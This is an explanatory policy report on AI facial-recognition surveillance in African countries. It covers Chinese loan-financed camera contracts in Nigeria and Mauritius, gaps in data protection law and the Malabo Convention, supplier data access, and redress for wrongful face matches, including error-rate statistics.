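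Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria already require by law a related study, a data protection impact assessment, before anyone processes personal data in a high-risk way. But the organisation that wants the data does this study itself, and it is likely to focus more on storage and security than on the freedom to protest. The laws also came late. Mauritius's act took effect in January 2018, less than a month after the police signed for their cameras, and Nigeria's came 13 years after its main contract.

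### Loans tied to the supplier

A typical African purchase consists of 2,000 to 5,000 cameras and a command centre, according to ADF Magazine. As an example of how a government pays for one, the researchers cite a $250 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), Semafor reported. Such loans are "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services", according to the report, as quoted by Rest of World.

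The terms are attractive. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project*, an entry in an American research lab's database of Chinese lending, describes a 2018 loan for the system in Mauritius at 2% interest, repayable over 20 years with no principal due for the first seven. AidData puts the loan's "grant element" at 56%, which means the low interest and late repayment are worth as much as a gift of 56% of the loan, compared with borrowing at a much higher standard rate.

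A subsidized loan is only worth having if the system's price is fair, and a tied loan removes the rival bids that would test that price. On the Mauritian terms, borrowing $100 million costs about as much as paying $44 million in cash today. If a competitor would have installed an equivalent system for $40 million, the loan has left the country $4 million worse off. The seven-year delay in repaying the principal also makes ministers less careful, because their successors will probably have to repay it.

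Rest of World reported that, according to the study, private Chinese banks had financed the surveillance systems, but Wakabi, who co-edited the study, told CIVICUS that the banks were "state-linked". The loans that can be traced support Wakabi's account. China Eximbank financed the systems in Nigeria and Mauritius, the two countries with the highest known spending, and AidData classifies it as a state-owned policy bank, meaning one that lends to further its government's aims. "Private" is probably a reporting error, although commercial banks may have financed some of the other systems. The distinction matters because Wakabi also wants exporting states to control the financing of surveillance, and the Chinese government could instruct its own bank to demand an impact assessment before releasing any money.

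Borrowing governments often keep the terms secret on security grounds. In Mauritius, the prime minister cited national security in parliament, according to the local newspaper L'Express. In Nigeria, the contract reportedly prohibited discussing it in public (Fortune 2016).

### Nigeria's $470 million contract

Nigeria's system has one of the longest public records, because legislators and campaigners have been asking about it since 2011. In August 2010 the government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE for a National Public Security Communication System. Fortune reported that the government held no competitive tender. China Eximbank lent $399.5 million, or 85% of the price, at 2.5% interest until 2030, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit*, and Nigeria paid the other $70.5 million.

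Many Nigerian accounts put the Chinese loan at $460 million, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. The finance ministry's figures, which ITEdgeNews published in 2026, match AidData's. According to the ministry, the bank paid out $399.5 million in ten instalments between 2011 and 2013, and ZTE received its money through the Bank of China's branch in Shenzhen, where the company is based.

Cameras were only one part of the purchase. Nigeria Communications Week's *Reps Insist on ZTE Probe over $470m CCTV Contract* lists 2,000 solar-powered cameras, half for Abuja and half for Lagos, 37 switch rooms, 37 emergency response systems, 38 video conference systems, 37 police database systems, six emergency vehicles and 1.5 million telephone lines. AidData adds that the nationwide telephone network needed 675 base stations.

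ZTE says it completed the work between 2011 and 2012. The network then lay idle for years because it cost too much to run, and vandals damaged it badly. According to a Nigerian news agency report quoted by AidData, "virtually all" of the camera equipment had gone, much of it knocked down by motorists. Nigeria still had to repay the loan. By the end of 2020 it had paid $92 million of the principal and $89 million in interest, and it owed another $307 million.

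The House of Representatives first investigated the award in 2011. A later House ordered another inquiry because nobody had acted on an earlier panel's report, according to TheCable's *Again, Reps to probe $470m CCTV contract*. In 2014 a federal court told the anti-corruption police to look for corruption in the award. SERAP, a Nigerian campaign group, brought a case under the country's Freedom of Information Act. In 2023 another federal judge ruled in that case that the government must account for the loan and publish the contractors' names and what it had paid them, according to SERAP's *Failed Abuja CCTV project*.

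The House opened another inquiry in late 2025 and questioned ZTE at a hearing that Vanguard dates to 14 April 2026. ZTE's representative, Irene Momoh, said the company had supplied everything in the contract's bill of quantities, or itemised list, but could not confirm that any of it still worked. Momoh said ZTE had agreed to three months of maintenance and extended this to six before handing over the system, and that the government then failed to fund further maintenance. These details come from The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *$460m CCTV Probe*.

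The members also disagreed with Momoh about where the equipment was. Momoh said ZTE had put cameras in Abuja and Lagos. One member had police ministry records listing installations in Edo State, but said the installations did not exist. Another said the same of Ekiti State. Nigeria's 36 states and capital territory make 37, so the records may refer to the switch rooms and emergency systems, with one of each per state. A published bill of quantities would have settled the matter, and people in Edo could have looked for the equipment in 2012.

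The committee told the central bank to stop paying ZTE until the company explained itself. According to the finance ministry, however, the last instalment of the loan was paid out in 2013, so there may have been no payments left to stop. The ministry also told SERAP that it lacks detailed records of which Nigerian subcontractors received money, according to Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract*. *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (Diarra, 2026) reported that the House was still investigating in November 2026.

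### What $47,000 per camera means

The IDS figures for Nigeria work out at $47,000 per camera. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*, says the $470 million in those figures was for the 2010 system. If this is right, the calculation divides the price of one contract by a camera count that includes thousands bought under other contracts. The table shows how much the cost per camera depends on the choice of figures.

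| Calculation | Cost per camera |
|---|---|
| $470 million ÷ 10,000 cameras in the IDS count | $47,000 |
| $470 million ÷ 2,000 cameras in the 2010 contract | $235,000 |
| $47 million ÷ 2,000 cameras, if a tenth of the contract price was for cameras | $23,500 |

The one-tenth share is only an illustration, because published accounts of the contract do not break down its price. A fair price also depends on what the cameras can do and how long the supplier maintains them, so it is impossible to tell without the contract whether $47,000 is low or excessive.

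Onyeagoro's identification also raises doubts about whether Nigeria is Africa's biggest buyer of AI surveillance. Semafor describes the $470 million as spending on facial recognition and number plate recognition, but neither AidData nor Nigeria Communications Week lists either technology in the 2010 contract. Much of the money may have bought a police telephone network that later fell out of use. Nigeria could still be the biggest buyer if its later purchases were large, but then its total spending would be well above $470 million.

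### What Mauritius's auditors could see

The IDS figure of $456 million for Mauritius needs a similar correction. In December 2017 the police signed two 20-year leases with Mauritius Telecom, which is partly state-owned. One was for the cameras and command centre, at $410 million, and the other was for police radios, at $46 million. Together they total $456 million, so the IDS figure appears to be what Mauritius has promised to pay over 20 years, not what it has spent.

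According to AidData, the government owed $13 million at the start, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13, plus $2.3 million a year for the radios. A later addition for steel camera poles costs about $0.7 million a year at first. If the annual payments began in 2019, Mauritius would have paid about $150 million by early 2026, a third of the amount in the IDS count. The cost of $110,000 for each of the 4,143 cameras also looks less strange when spread over the lease, at about $5,500 a year including the radios.

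The project began as talks about upgrading the police's existing cameras, L'Express reported, before Huawei made its unsolicited offer in 2015. When the National Audit Office asked to see the two leases, the police showed it only extracts because both contained non-disclosure clauses. The constitution gives the director of audit access to all public records, so the auditors called the constitutionality of the clauses "questionable". The prime minister told parliament that the auditors should have asked the attorney general for advice, according to Mauritius Times' *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers*. The newspaper reproduces one of the clauses, whose title refers to "Proprietary Information", or business secrets.

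Some details still became public, including that the system was due to be complete in June 2019 but by January 2021 had smart cameras at only 756 of 2,000 sites and one of its seven local command centres. Some cameras had serial numbers that did not match the specifications. The auditors received no evidence that anyone had checked whether the lease payments were fair. That check was important because the leases, including the poles, come to more than six times the Chinese loan. The difference may cover the rest of Huawei's price, 20 years of maintenance and Mauritius Telecom's profit, but outsiders cannot tell how much went to each.

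### When to publish, and what

The table lists what a government could publish at each of four points in a purchase, with an example from Nigeria or Mauritius of what earlier publication might have exposed.

| Step | What to publish | What this might have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | The lender, interest, guarantees, repayment dates and any condition on suppliers | Nigeria took on a debt that would run until 2030 |
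| Tender | The problem to solve, the functions required, every bid, and the reasons for any direct award | Mauritius was considering an offer it had not requested |
| Contract | Itemised prices, software functions, maintenance, delivery dates and penalties | Nigeria's contract came with three months of maintenance |
| Audit | Payments made, equipment delivered, the share still working and any effect on crime | Mauritius had cameras at 38% of the planned sites |

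Loan approval is the best time to intervene, because the government has not yet committed itself. Parliament should see the draft contract and the impact assessment along with the loan, because members who see only the loan will find little to object to besides the amount. The published contract should also state who can access the data.

A tied loan makes an ordinary tender impossible, but the government can keep some competition by asking several of the eligible companies to bid, or by publishing an unsolicited offer and giving rivals a few months to beat it. If the lender insists on one supplier, an independent engineer can still compare its prices with those other countries paid, which is much easier if those countries have published them.

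Loan instalments could also be tied to public disclosure. China Eximbank released Nigeria's loan in ten parts. If each had depended on a public certificate showing what ZTE had installed and whether it worked, legislators could have learned of any problem within months. Disclosure can also continue after delivery. An opinion piece from the Institute of Development Studies proposes that an independent oversight body report every year on the procurement and use of surveillance technology.

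Open procurement protects public money better than it protects privacy. Motorists have knocked down Abuja's network. An honest tender in 2010 might have given the city a working one, which could track far more people. The Edgelands Institute notes that African cities lack policies requiring agencies to consider civil liberties and public trust alongside financial cost and public safety benefits. A ministry that published only its prices would still not have to consider either.

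### Whether disclosure helps criminals

The risk of publishing these documents depends on what they contain. The usual objection is that criminals will read them too, but a kidnapper gains nothing from knowing the interest rate on a loan, the winning bidder or the total number of cameras in a city. In the Nigerian case, the judge held that accounting for the loan was in the public interest, according to Arise News. The order covered payments, contractors and the state of the project, none of which would help anyone avoid a camera.

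Deciding whether to publish camera positions is harder. Most street cameras are in plain view, and seeing one may deter thieves. But a complete map would spare gangs from having to scout routes, and it would expose cameras that detectives had hidden for a single investigation. The police could publish the number of permanent cameras in each district and give their exact positions to the oversight body. Residents would then know whether the cameras were concentrated in opposition areas, as is suspected in Mozambique.

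Detection methods deserve the most protection. They include the score at which the software raises an alert, the angles at which it misses a face, the names on the watchlist and the layout of the network. The current list of broken cameras needs the same protection, although the percentage out of order is safe to publish. The contract itself may contain sensitive details, such as an exact model number and software version, which could help a hacker look up known weaknesses. The government can black out those lines and still publish the price and function of each type of equipment.

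Secrecy can itself weaken security. Criminals in Abuja could see that the cameras were gone, while taxpayers kept repaying the loan without knowing what they had bought. A public record of failures might have embarrassed ministers into repairing or cancelling the system.

The objection is weakest when a government raises it against its own auditors. An auditor with security clearance can read an unredacted contract at police headquarters and publish only the findings on cost and delivery. Mauritius's auditors asked for no more than that, but a commercial confidentiality clause prevented it.

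## Data protection and control over data held by suppliers

The contract with a supplier also affects who can see the footage and who keeps copies. According to Biometric Update, the IDS report calls for limits on how long technology providers may keep data, and for contracts that protect data sovereignty and limit sharing across borders. Data sovereignty is a state's control over where data about its people is stored and who can access it. These recommendations restrain suppliers more than police. A government could follow both and still keep images of every face indefinitely in its own data centre, so the police need limits as well.

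### One face, from capture to deletion

Suppose a nurse walks past a police camera at Lusaka's main bus station on the way to work. The police are not looking for her. Her image can go through six stages, and each needs its own rule:

1. Capture: the camera films her face. A purpose limit applies from this moment. If the police installed the camera to deal with robberies, nobody may later use the picture to see who attends a union meeting.
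2. Template: software converts the face into numbers. It should do this only during an authorised search, because a template makes her easy to find among millions of people.
3. Match: the software compares the template with the watchlist. If nothing matches, it erases the template within seconds and logs nothing about her.
4. Storage: the video goes to the data centre. A retention limit fixes the day on which it must disappear. Until then, encryption and individual logins protect it.
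5. Sharing: another agency, or the supplier's engineer, asks for a copy. The recipient needs a written reason that fits the original purpose, and must delete the copy on the original date.
6. Deletion: the system automatically erases the video, its backups and any templates. Inspectors then try to retrieve an old file to check that it has gone.

If the camera happens to record a robbery, the police can keep those minutes until the trial and any appeal are over.

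A retention limit that mentions only video would leave a large gap, because it would not cover face templates. A typical template takes up about two kilobytes. If a city's cameras record a million faces a day, a year of templates comes to about 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A high-definition camera produces roughly 20 gigabytes of video a day, so a thousand cameras would produce about 27 times as much data in a day as the templates take up in a year. Storage costs therefore give the police a reason to delete video, but hardly any reason to delete templates. Mutuma notes that falling storage costs have already removed some practical obstacles to mass surveillance.

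Limits on storage time matter because sightings accumulate. The journalist Heidi Swart told ADF Magazine that stored footage can give "an accurate map of a person's movements over time". If a nurse passes eight cameras on each of five working days, a seven-day limit leaves about 40 sightings, mostly of the same route. A year's archive would hold about 2,000, and the unusual ones could reveal visits to a clinic, a church or a political party's office.

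Press accounts of the IDS report do not give a number of days for the limit on keeping footage. The police could help parliament choose one by publishing how old footage is when detectives request it. If detectives nearly always request it within a week, most of a one-year archive serves no investigation. But a short limit could cause footage to be deleted before a crime is reported, since some victims, particularly of sexual violence, come forward weeks later.

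City departments in Oakland, California, must state what data a new surveillance tool will collect, how long they will keep it and who will have access, according to the Edgelands Institute. Even for its national identity scheme, Maisha Namba, Kenya has not settled who governs the data, who can see it and on what conditions, according to the institute's *Reimagining Digital Social Contract Africa*.

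### What the data protection acts require

General data protection acts already contain many of these rules. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 44 African countries with such laws and 37 with working data protection authorities. Ten of the 11 countries in the IDS report have a general act, and the other, Mozambique, still had none in 2025.

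The acts broadly require an organisation to state its purpose, collect no more than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary and store it securely. Most add stricter rules for biometric data such as face templates. A shopping centre in Nairobi that scans customers' faces has to meet these duties, but the police can avoid many of them, as the table shows.

| Country and year of act | Status of biometric data | Main exception for police or security services |
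|---|---|---|
| Algeria (2018) | Not on the original list of sensitive data | Data for national defence and security |
| Egypt (2020) | Sensitive | Data that the interior ministry, army or intelligence service holds |
| Kenya (2019) | Sensitive | National security or public interest |
| Mauritius (2017) | Special category | National security, defence or public security, if the prime minister considers it necessary |
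| Nigeria (2023) | Sensitive | Crime and national security, but the basic principles still apply |
| Rwanda (2021) | Sensitive | No consent needed for tasks in the public interest |
| Senegal (2008) | Needs the regulator's authorisation | Government can approve security files by decree after hearing the regulator |
| Uganda (2019) | Not on the list of special data | No consent needed for national security or crime |
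| Zambia (2021) | Sensitive | National security, defence, public order and crime |
| Zimbabwe (2021) | Normally needs written consent | No consent needed under national security laws |

Egypt's exception is among the broadest because it covers whole institutions. The interior ministry runs the police, so police footage falls outside the act whether officers are investigating a murder or watching a newspaper office. In Mauritius, a certificate from the prime minister is conclusive in court, which leaves a judge little to examine.

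Uganda's act lists exceptions to individual rules, but a report quoted by GhanaWeb (2025) describes them as excluding national security processing from the act altogether. The practical difference is small, since the police can describe almost any use of the Kampala cameras as security or crime prevention. Saki (2025) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *Privacy and cross-border data transfer in Zimbabwe*, that Zimbabwe's legal framework focuses on national security and fails to balance it against other interests.

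Nigeria's data protection act offers more protection than its list of exceptions suggests. Police investigating crimes are exempt from many of its detailed duties, but they are still bound by its principles on purpose, retention and security. A Nigerian who found that the police had kept face templates of all passers-by for five years could argue that this breached the act. The police would reply that five years was "necessary", a term the act does not define as a number of days. A camera law therefore needs to set a specific retention limit, even in a country with a good general data protection act.

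Parliaments could also narrow the exceptions for police by exempting them only from duties that would obstruct an investigation. Telling a suspect about a search too early would obstruct one, so a delay is reasonable. The security and retention rules can apply to the police in full, because strong passwords don't obstruct investigations and very few investigations depend on keeping facial images of people whom nobody suspects.

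### The Malabo Convention

The African Union (2014) adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, to give the continent common rules. The treaty needed 15 ratifications and did not enter into force until 8 June 2023.

Article 13 of the convention sets out principles on purpose, storage, accuracy, transparency and security, and the convention obliges organisations not to store data for too long, according to a summary by the Media Institute of Southern Africa. Article 10 requires the national data protection authority to authorise the processing of biometric data. But for government files on state security or crime, it requires only a law or regulation that the government adopts after hearing the authority's advice. Article 9 also allows exceptions for public security under existing national laws, so the convention leaves most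 national exceptions in place.

An official African Union (2024) list dated 8 July 2024 shows that five of the 11 countries had ratified the treaty: Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. Nigeria had signed but not ratified it, and Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe had done neither. MISA's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe’s Digital Sector* calls Zimbabwe a signatory, but the list shows no signature.

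The number of parties to the Malabo Convention has since risen from 16. Droitnumerique.cd's *News Juritech* (2025) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo became the 19th in June 2025, and Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026) gives a total of 20 without naming the newest members. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) put the share of African states that had ratified below a third in October 2025, although 19 of 55 is about 35%. It also confirmed that Algeria and Nigeria had not ratified.

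Kenya had not joined the Malabo Convention by September 2026. Its Cabinet approved ratification in 2025, but the National Assembly had yet to vote, according to Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*. The article describes a policy brief that supports ratification but also asks the government to attach a declaration of Kenya's sovereignty over national-security data. If officials read that phrase to include police footage, the declaration would weaken the treaty's protection of data from surveillance cameras.

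Ratification does not guarantee better law, and for now the treaty mainly gives campaigners and lawyers a standard to cite. Mozambique joined in 2019 and still lacked a general data protection act six years later, while Kenya has had one since 2019 without joining. Zambia ratified the treaty in 2020, yet CIPESA (2025) urged its parliament to redraft two new cyber laws so that they comply with the treaty and other human rights standards. According to the Youth Democracy Cohort, critics complain that the treaty has no mechanism to monitor compliance and that its wording leaves room for repression.

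### What suppliers are known to have done

The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* relays a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials spy on political opponents. Mutuma describes similar help in Zambia. Huawei denied the allegations. CMS lists the Ugandan case among the findings of the IDS report, but this is probably not independent confirmation of the Journal's story.

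The technicians were helping the customer, whose officials wanted private communications rather than street footage. The Journal found no evidence of spying for Beijing. The case is therefore good evidence that a supplier's staff can take part in domestic repression, but it does not support the claim that African footage goes to China.

Other cases fit that suspicion better. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, a gift from China, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report. The same year, Zimbabwe made a deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk under which, according to press reports, the company would train its facial recognition software on Zimbabwean faces. It is unclear how many images CloudWalk received, if any. No public account of the IDS report documents a supplier copying footage from any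 of the 11 countries' camera networks.

Outsiders can also break in without the supplier's help. In 2021 a researcher found a flaw in many Hikvision cameras that let an attacker take control without a password, and Hikvision issued a fix. The flaw is not evidence that the company spied on anyone. Because somebody has to repair such flaws, a government cannot simply shut the supplier out.

Wakabi told CIVICUS that the systems create a long-term dependence on outside vendors for maintenance, management and upgrades. A contract could reduce this dependence and limit the supplier's access by requiring that:

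- all footage, templates and backups stay in the country, including files that engineers copy to diagnose faults;
- the supplier can log in remotely only when a local official opens a session, which the system records and then closes;
- the government holds the encryption keys;
- the supplier may not use people's faces to train or test its products;
- the supplier deletes any copies within days of finishing a repair and pays a penalty if it keeps them;
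- the government can export its data in a common format and has enough documentation to hire another company.

These terms do little unless someone on the government's side can check that the supplier follows them. Local engineers must be able to see what data leaves the network, but a new buyer will often depend on the supplier to train them. A ministry whose loan ties it to one supplier also has less power to insist on terms the supplier dislikes.

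### The limits of data sovereignty

Storing data on domestic servers does not by itself prevent foreign access. An engineer in Shenzhen with a valid password can open a file stored in Lusaka. Foreign laws can also apply to data stored in the country. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2018 American law lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The contract therefore has to limit who can access the data as well as where it is stored, preferably so that the supplier has nothing it could hand over.

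Even complete protection from foreign access would not help a Ugandan protester who fears the Ugandan police. The police already store the footage in their own command centre, and a sovereignty clause would strengthen their control of it.

Data sovereignty can also help a repressive government directly. Zambia's data protection act requires organisations to store sensitive personal data in the country, and Rwanda's requires local storage unless the regulator permits otherwise. Such rules keep hospital files away from foreign companies, but they also keep records within reach of the police. Suppose a Zambian human rights group holds medical records of protesters whom the police have beaten. Storing them on a server abroad would protect them from a police raid but could break the law.

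In remarks published by CIPESA, Lilian Nalwoga argued that work on cybersecurity and digital sovereignty is eroding privacy, weakening encryption and enabling mass collection of biometric data across Africa. APA News' *Africa adopts five-year roadmap for digital sovereignty* describes a roadmap for 2026 to 2030 that treats personal data protection as a matter of national security. This may bring regulators more money and attention, but it may also encourage ministers to treat personal data as state property in countries whose data protection acts exempt national security.

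A better design would divide control within the country. The police could watch live video and open the last two days of footage, while a court held a second encryption key for anything older. Neither the supplier nor a police commander could browse the archive alone. This would be a real obstacle in Kenya, where judges have stopped government data projects, but a much weaker one in Egypt, where the court might hand over the key.

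### The dispute over the focus on China

The IDS report's subtitle describes it as a map of "Chinese AI surveillance". According to the institute's press text, which IPS carried, South Korean, Israeli and American companies also supply the technology, but the vast majority is Chinese. Critics of the emphasis on China therefore dispute its political meaning more than the market figures.

Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that presenting Chinese technology as an exceptional threat overlooks a wider market in intrusive tools. Many governments in the Global South see American warnings as geopolitical, partly because Western firms and security agencies have long been active in the same trade. Jili's example of that trade is Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The warnings can also be wrong about why governments buy Chinese technology.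 In Kenya, the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping centre exposed security failures, and a Huawei system gave the government a visible way to respond.

CSIS's analysis of Chinese smart cities is an example of the approach Jili criticises, since its title is a question about whether the United States should be concerned. ADF Magazine, which has given the IDS report some of its fullest coverage, belongs to the US military. An African minister has some reason to discount both sources, even where their facts are right.

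Earlier research supports Jili's argument about demand. Hicks (2022), in *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a rapid review published by IDS, found that almost all the reports it consulted identified the quality of a country's governance as the main factor in whether its government used such technology for repression. The review found no reports of the Chinese state pressuring countries to buy, but this is weak evidence that no pressure exists, because officials who gave in to it would be unlikely to disclose it. Mutuma also warns against raising alarm about foreign involvement in Africa without proof.

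In the same article, Jili warns that the Chinese systems bring security weaknesses and technological dependence, and argues that Kenya's hurried loan arrangements weakened competition and accountability. Jili had made a related point in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, whose subtitle describes the spread of these tools as "the leasing of African sovereignty". Marina Rudyak, a professor of Chinese foreign policy at Heidelberg University, has an ideological concern. According to ADF Magazine, Rudyak said that China presents the systems as instruments of stability, within a model that depends on controlling public space and on the absence of dissent.

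Jili has the better argument on how to write the safeguards. If Uganda replaced every Huawei camera with a South Korean one, the same officers would control the same watchlist. Laws on retention, access and purpose should therefore apply to every supplier. The focus on China still makes sense for questions of finance and dependence, since Chinese companies and banks dominate both. When a government cannot change its maintenance company, the reason is usually in a Chinese contract.

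### Duties of exporting states and donors

Wakabi also told CIVICUS that exporting states and donors should control the sale and financing of these tools more strictly and help fund independent monitoring.

An exporting state could require a licence to sell facial recognition systems to police forces. The exporter would have to show that the buyer has a law on camera surveillance, an impact assessment and an overseer with access to the logs. The licence could also cover later software updates.

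Existing export rules are poorly suited to street cameras. The European Union's 2021 regulation lets governments block exports of cyber-surveillance tools that could be used for internal repression, but it defines these as tools for covert surveillance, which fits spyware better than street cameras. In 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision over abuses in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, but this did not restrict where the company could sell its cameras.

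Controls by Western states alone would also have a limited effect, because a buyer refused by a South Korean or Israeli company could turn to a Chinese one. China would have to take part, but its government has shown little sign of treating these exports as a human rights problem. Chinese lenders might still respond to financial risk. A bank that has seen a borrower repay a loan for a broken network has a commercial reason to ask for audits, but not to ask for protections for protesters.

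A contract term could let exporters disable face matching after the sale if the police abuse it. But that would give a foreign company control over part of a national security system, which data sovereignty is meant to prevent. The supplier could also disable face matching during a dispute over money or on its government's orders. The term would be safer if only a court in the buyer's country could trigger it, but it would then offer little protection where the courts are weak.

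Donors face fewer of these problems. They can pay for engineers who help regulators and civil society groups check where data goes, and they can attach conditions to their support for digital identity. For example, a donor funding a national register could withhold the money until the law bans connecting the register to street cameras.

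## Redress for people harmed by errors or abuse

Even with warrants, inspections and deletion rules, police will sometimes stop the wrong person or search for someone they had no right to follow. Redress lets that person have the error or abuse examined and stopped, and receive compensation. The IDS report, as quoted by ADF Magazine, found that all 11 countries "currently fail to provide adequate mechanisms for citizens to obtain remedy or redress". According to Biometric Update, the researchers want governments to create channels for redress that people can use easily.

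People in Kenya or Nigeria can already complain to a data protection regulator, but security exceptions may place police cameras outside its jurisdiction. *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa* (Dube, 2026) describes the same gap across the continent, where no independent body has clear jurisdiction over complaints about surveillance. In comments on Kenya's draft AI guidance, CIPESA argues that citizens should be able to challenge AI decisions by public bodies, and that security agencies must be subject to oversight.

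### Wrong matches and unlawful uses

A camera network can harm people by misidentifying them. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as his brother, who was on a watchlist. A camera network can also harm people by identifying them correctly for an illegal purpose, such as finding out which union members went to a march.

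People harmed by a wrong face match can often prove the mistake. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A union organiser who is correctly identified at a march cannot dispute the match. Her complaint depends on why an officer searched for her, and usually only police records can show that. More accurate software would have helped Osorio but would make the organiser easier to find, so a government cannot answer a complaint about political tracking by citing the accuracy of its cameras.

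### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a city's cameras scan one million faces in a day, and ten of them belong to people on the watchlist. If the software flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it raises nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct, despite the low error rate per face, because people who aren't on the watchlist outnumber those who are by about 100,000 to one.

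The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates. The share of correct alerts is the number of correct alerts divided by all alerts.

| False alerts per face scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0003% | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The 0.1% rate is the limit for British police, who must have fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In the example, more than 99% of alerts would be wrong if a force barely met this standard. London's Metropolitan Police reported the 0.0003% rate from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

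Even with a low error rate, most facial recognition alerts can be false if hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology. The error rate was about 0.0003%, even though the only alert was wrong.

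If Uganda's 5,000 cameras each matched 5,000 faces a day, London's error rate would produce about 75 false alerts daily. The real number could be much higher, because fixed street cameras often work in poor light, and both tests commissioned by Essex Police found that conditions affect performance.

### Measured error rates

Average rates can hide large differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search stored photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody images. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any match was an error. The table shows how often the software returned a match in these searches at a similarity threshold of 0.8.

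| Group | Searches that returned a wrong match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |

The figure for white people reflects two errors at most, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then found the right person in 91.9% of searches, compared with almost 100% with no threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the government has bought a replacement that police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

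These searches used still photographs, so the rates do not apply directly to live cameras. They are also weak evidence about the mainly Chinese systems in the 11 countries. The laboratory built its database from equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, whereas nearly every face in a Lagos database would be Black. A search of the same size there would compare a Black face with about three times as many other Black faces. If most false matches occur within a group, the error rate in Lagos could be well above 5.5% at the same setting. An African buyer could not learn this from a vendor's test on a mostly white or Chinese population.

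The evidence on live cameras is less clear. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's cameras. The system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist. It misidentified only six people, but four of them were Black, compared with a quarter of all the actors. If skin colour made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Essex Police nevertheless wrote that neither of its two studies found disproportionate false identification. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the same system supports that statement at the stricter settings, including the one the force now uses, but the Cambridge result is hard to reconcile with it.

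In London, eight of ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past were Black. Chance would produce eight or more about 5% of the time if half were Black, but only about once in 2,400 such samples if a quarter were.

Human checks catch many of these errors. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year, none of which led to an arrest, and says trained officers review every alert. But an arrest count leaves out people like Thompson, whom officers stopped in the street. Checks can also fail. Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian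 heritage.

### Notice has to come first

Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algeria section of the IDS report, has said that arrested protesters cannot know whether the police used cameras to find them. The police might instead have recognised them, traced their phones or got their names from an informer. A defence lawyer who does not know that a face search took place cannot question the match or ask who approved it. Wakabi similarly told CIVICUS that secrecy makes abuse hard to detect or challenge. The other parts of redress are therefore of little use unless people are told that surveillance was used on them.

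A rule could require every arrest record to state whether the police ran a face or number plate search, even if they did not. An officer who hid a search would then have to make a false entry, which an inspector could check against the system's log. After a street stop, officers could give the person a slip with the time, the place, a reference number and the address for complaints.

The police cannot notify everyone. A passer-by whose face matched nothing needs only a clear sign near the camera. If an operator dismisses a false alert without stopping anyone, the police do not know who the person was, and finding out would intrude on that person's privacy more than the alert did. British police also run about 25,000 searches of stored photographs a month, according to the Home Office, and the laboratory's test assumed that each could return up to 200 candidates. Writing to every candidate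 could take five million letters a month. The police could instead write to those they went on to investigate and let the others ask whether a search had returned their photograph.

Police can delay notice until the danger has passed, as South Africa's interception rules already allow. This addresses the usual objection that notice would alert suspects. For example, a kidnapper who learned that detectives had searched for his car would change cars and might kill the hostage, so the detectives could tell him after the arrest.

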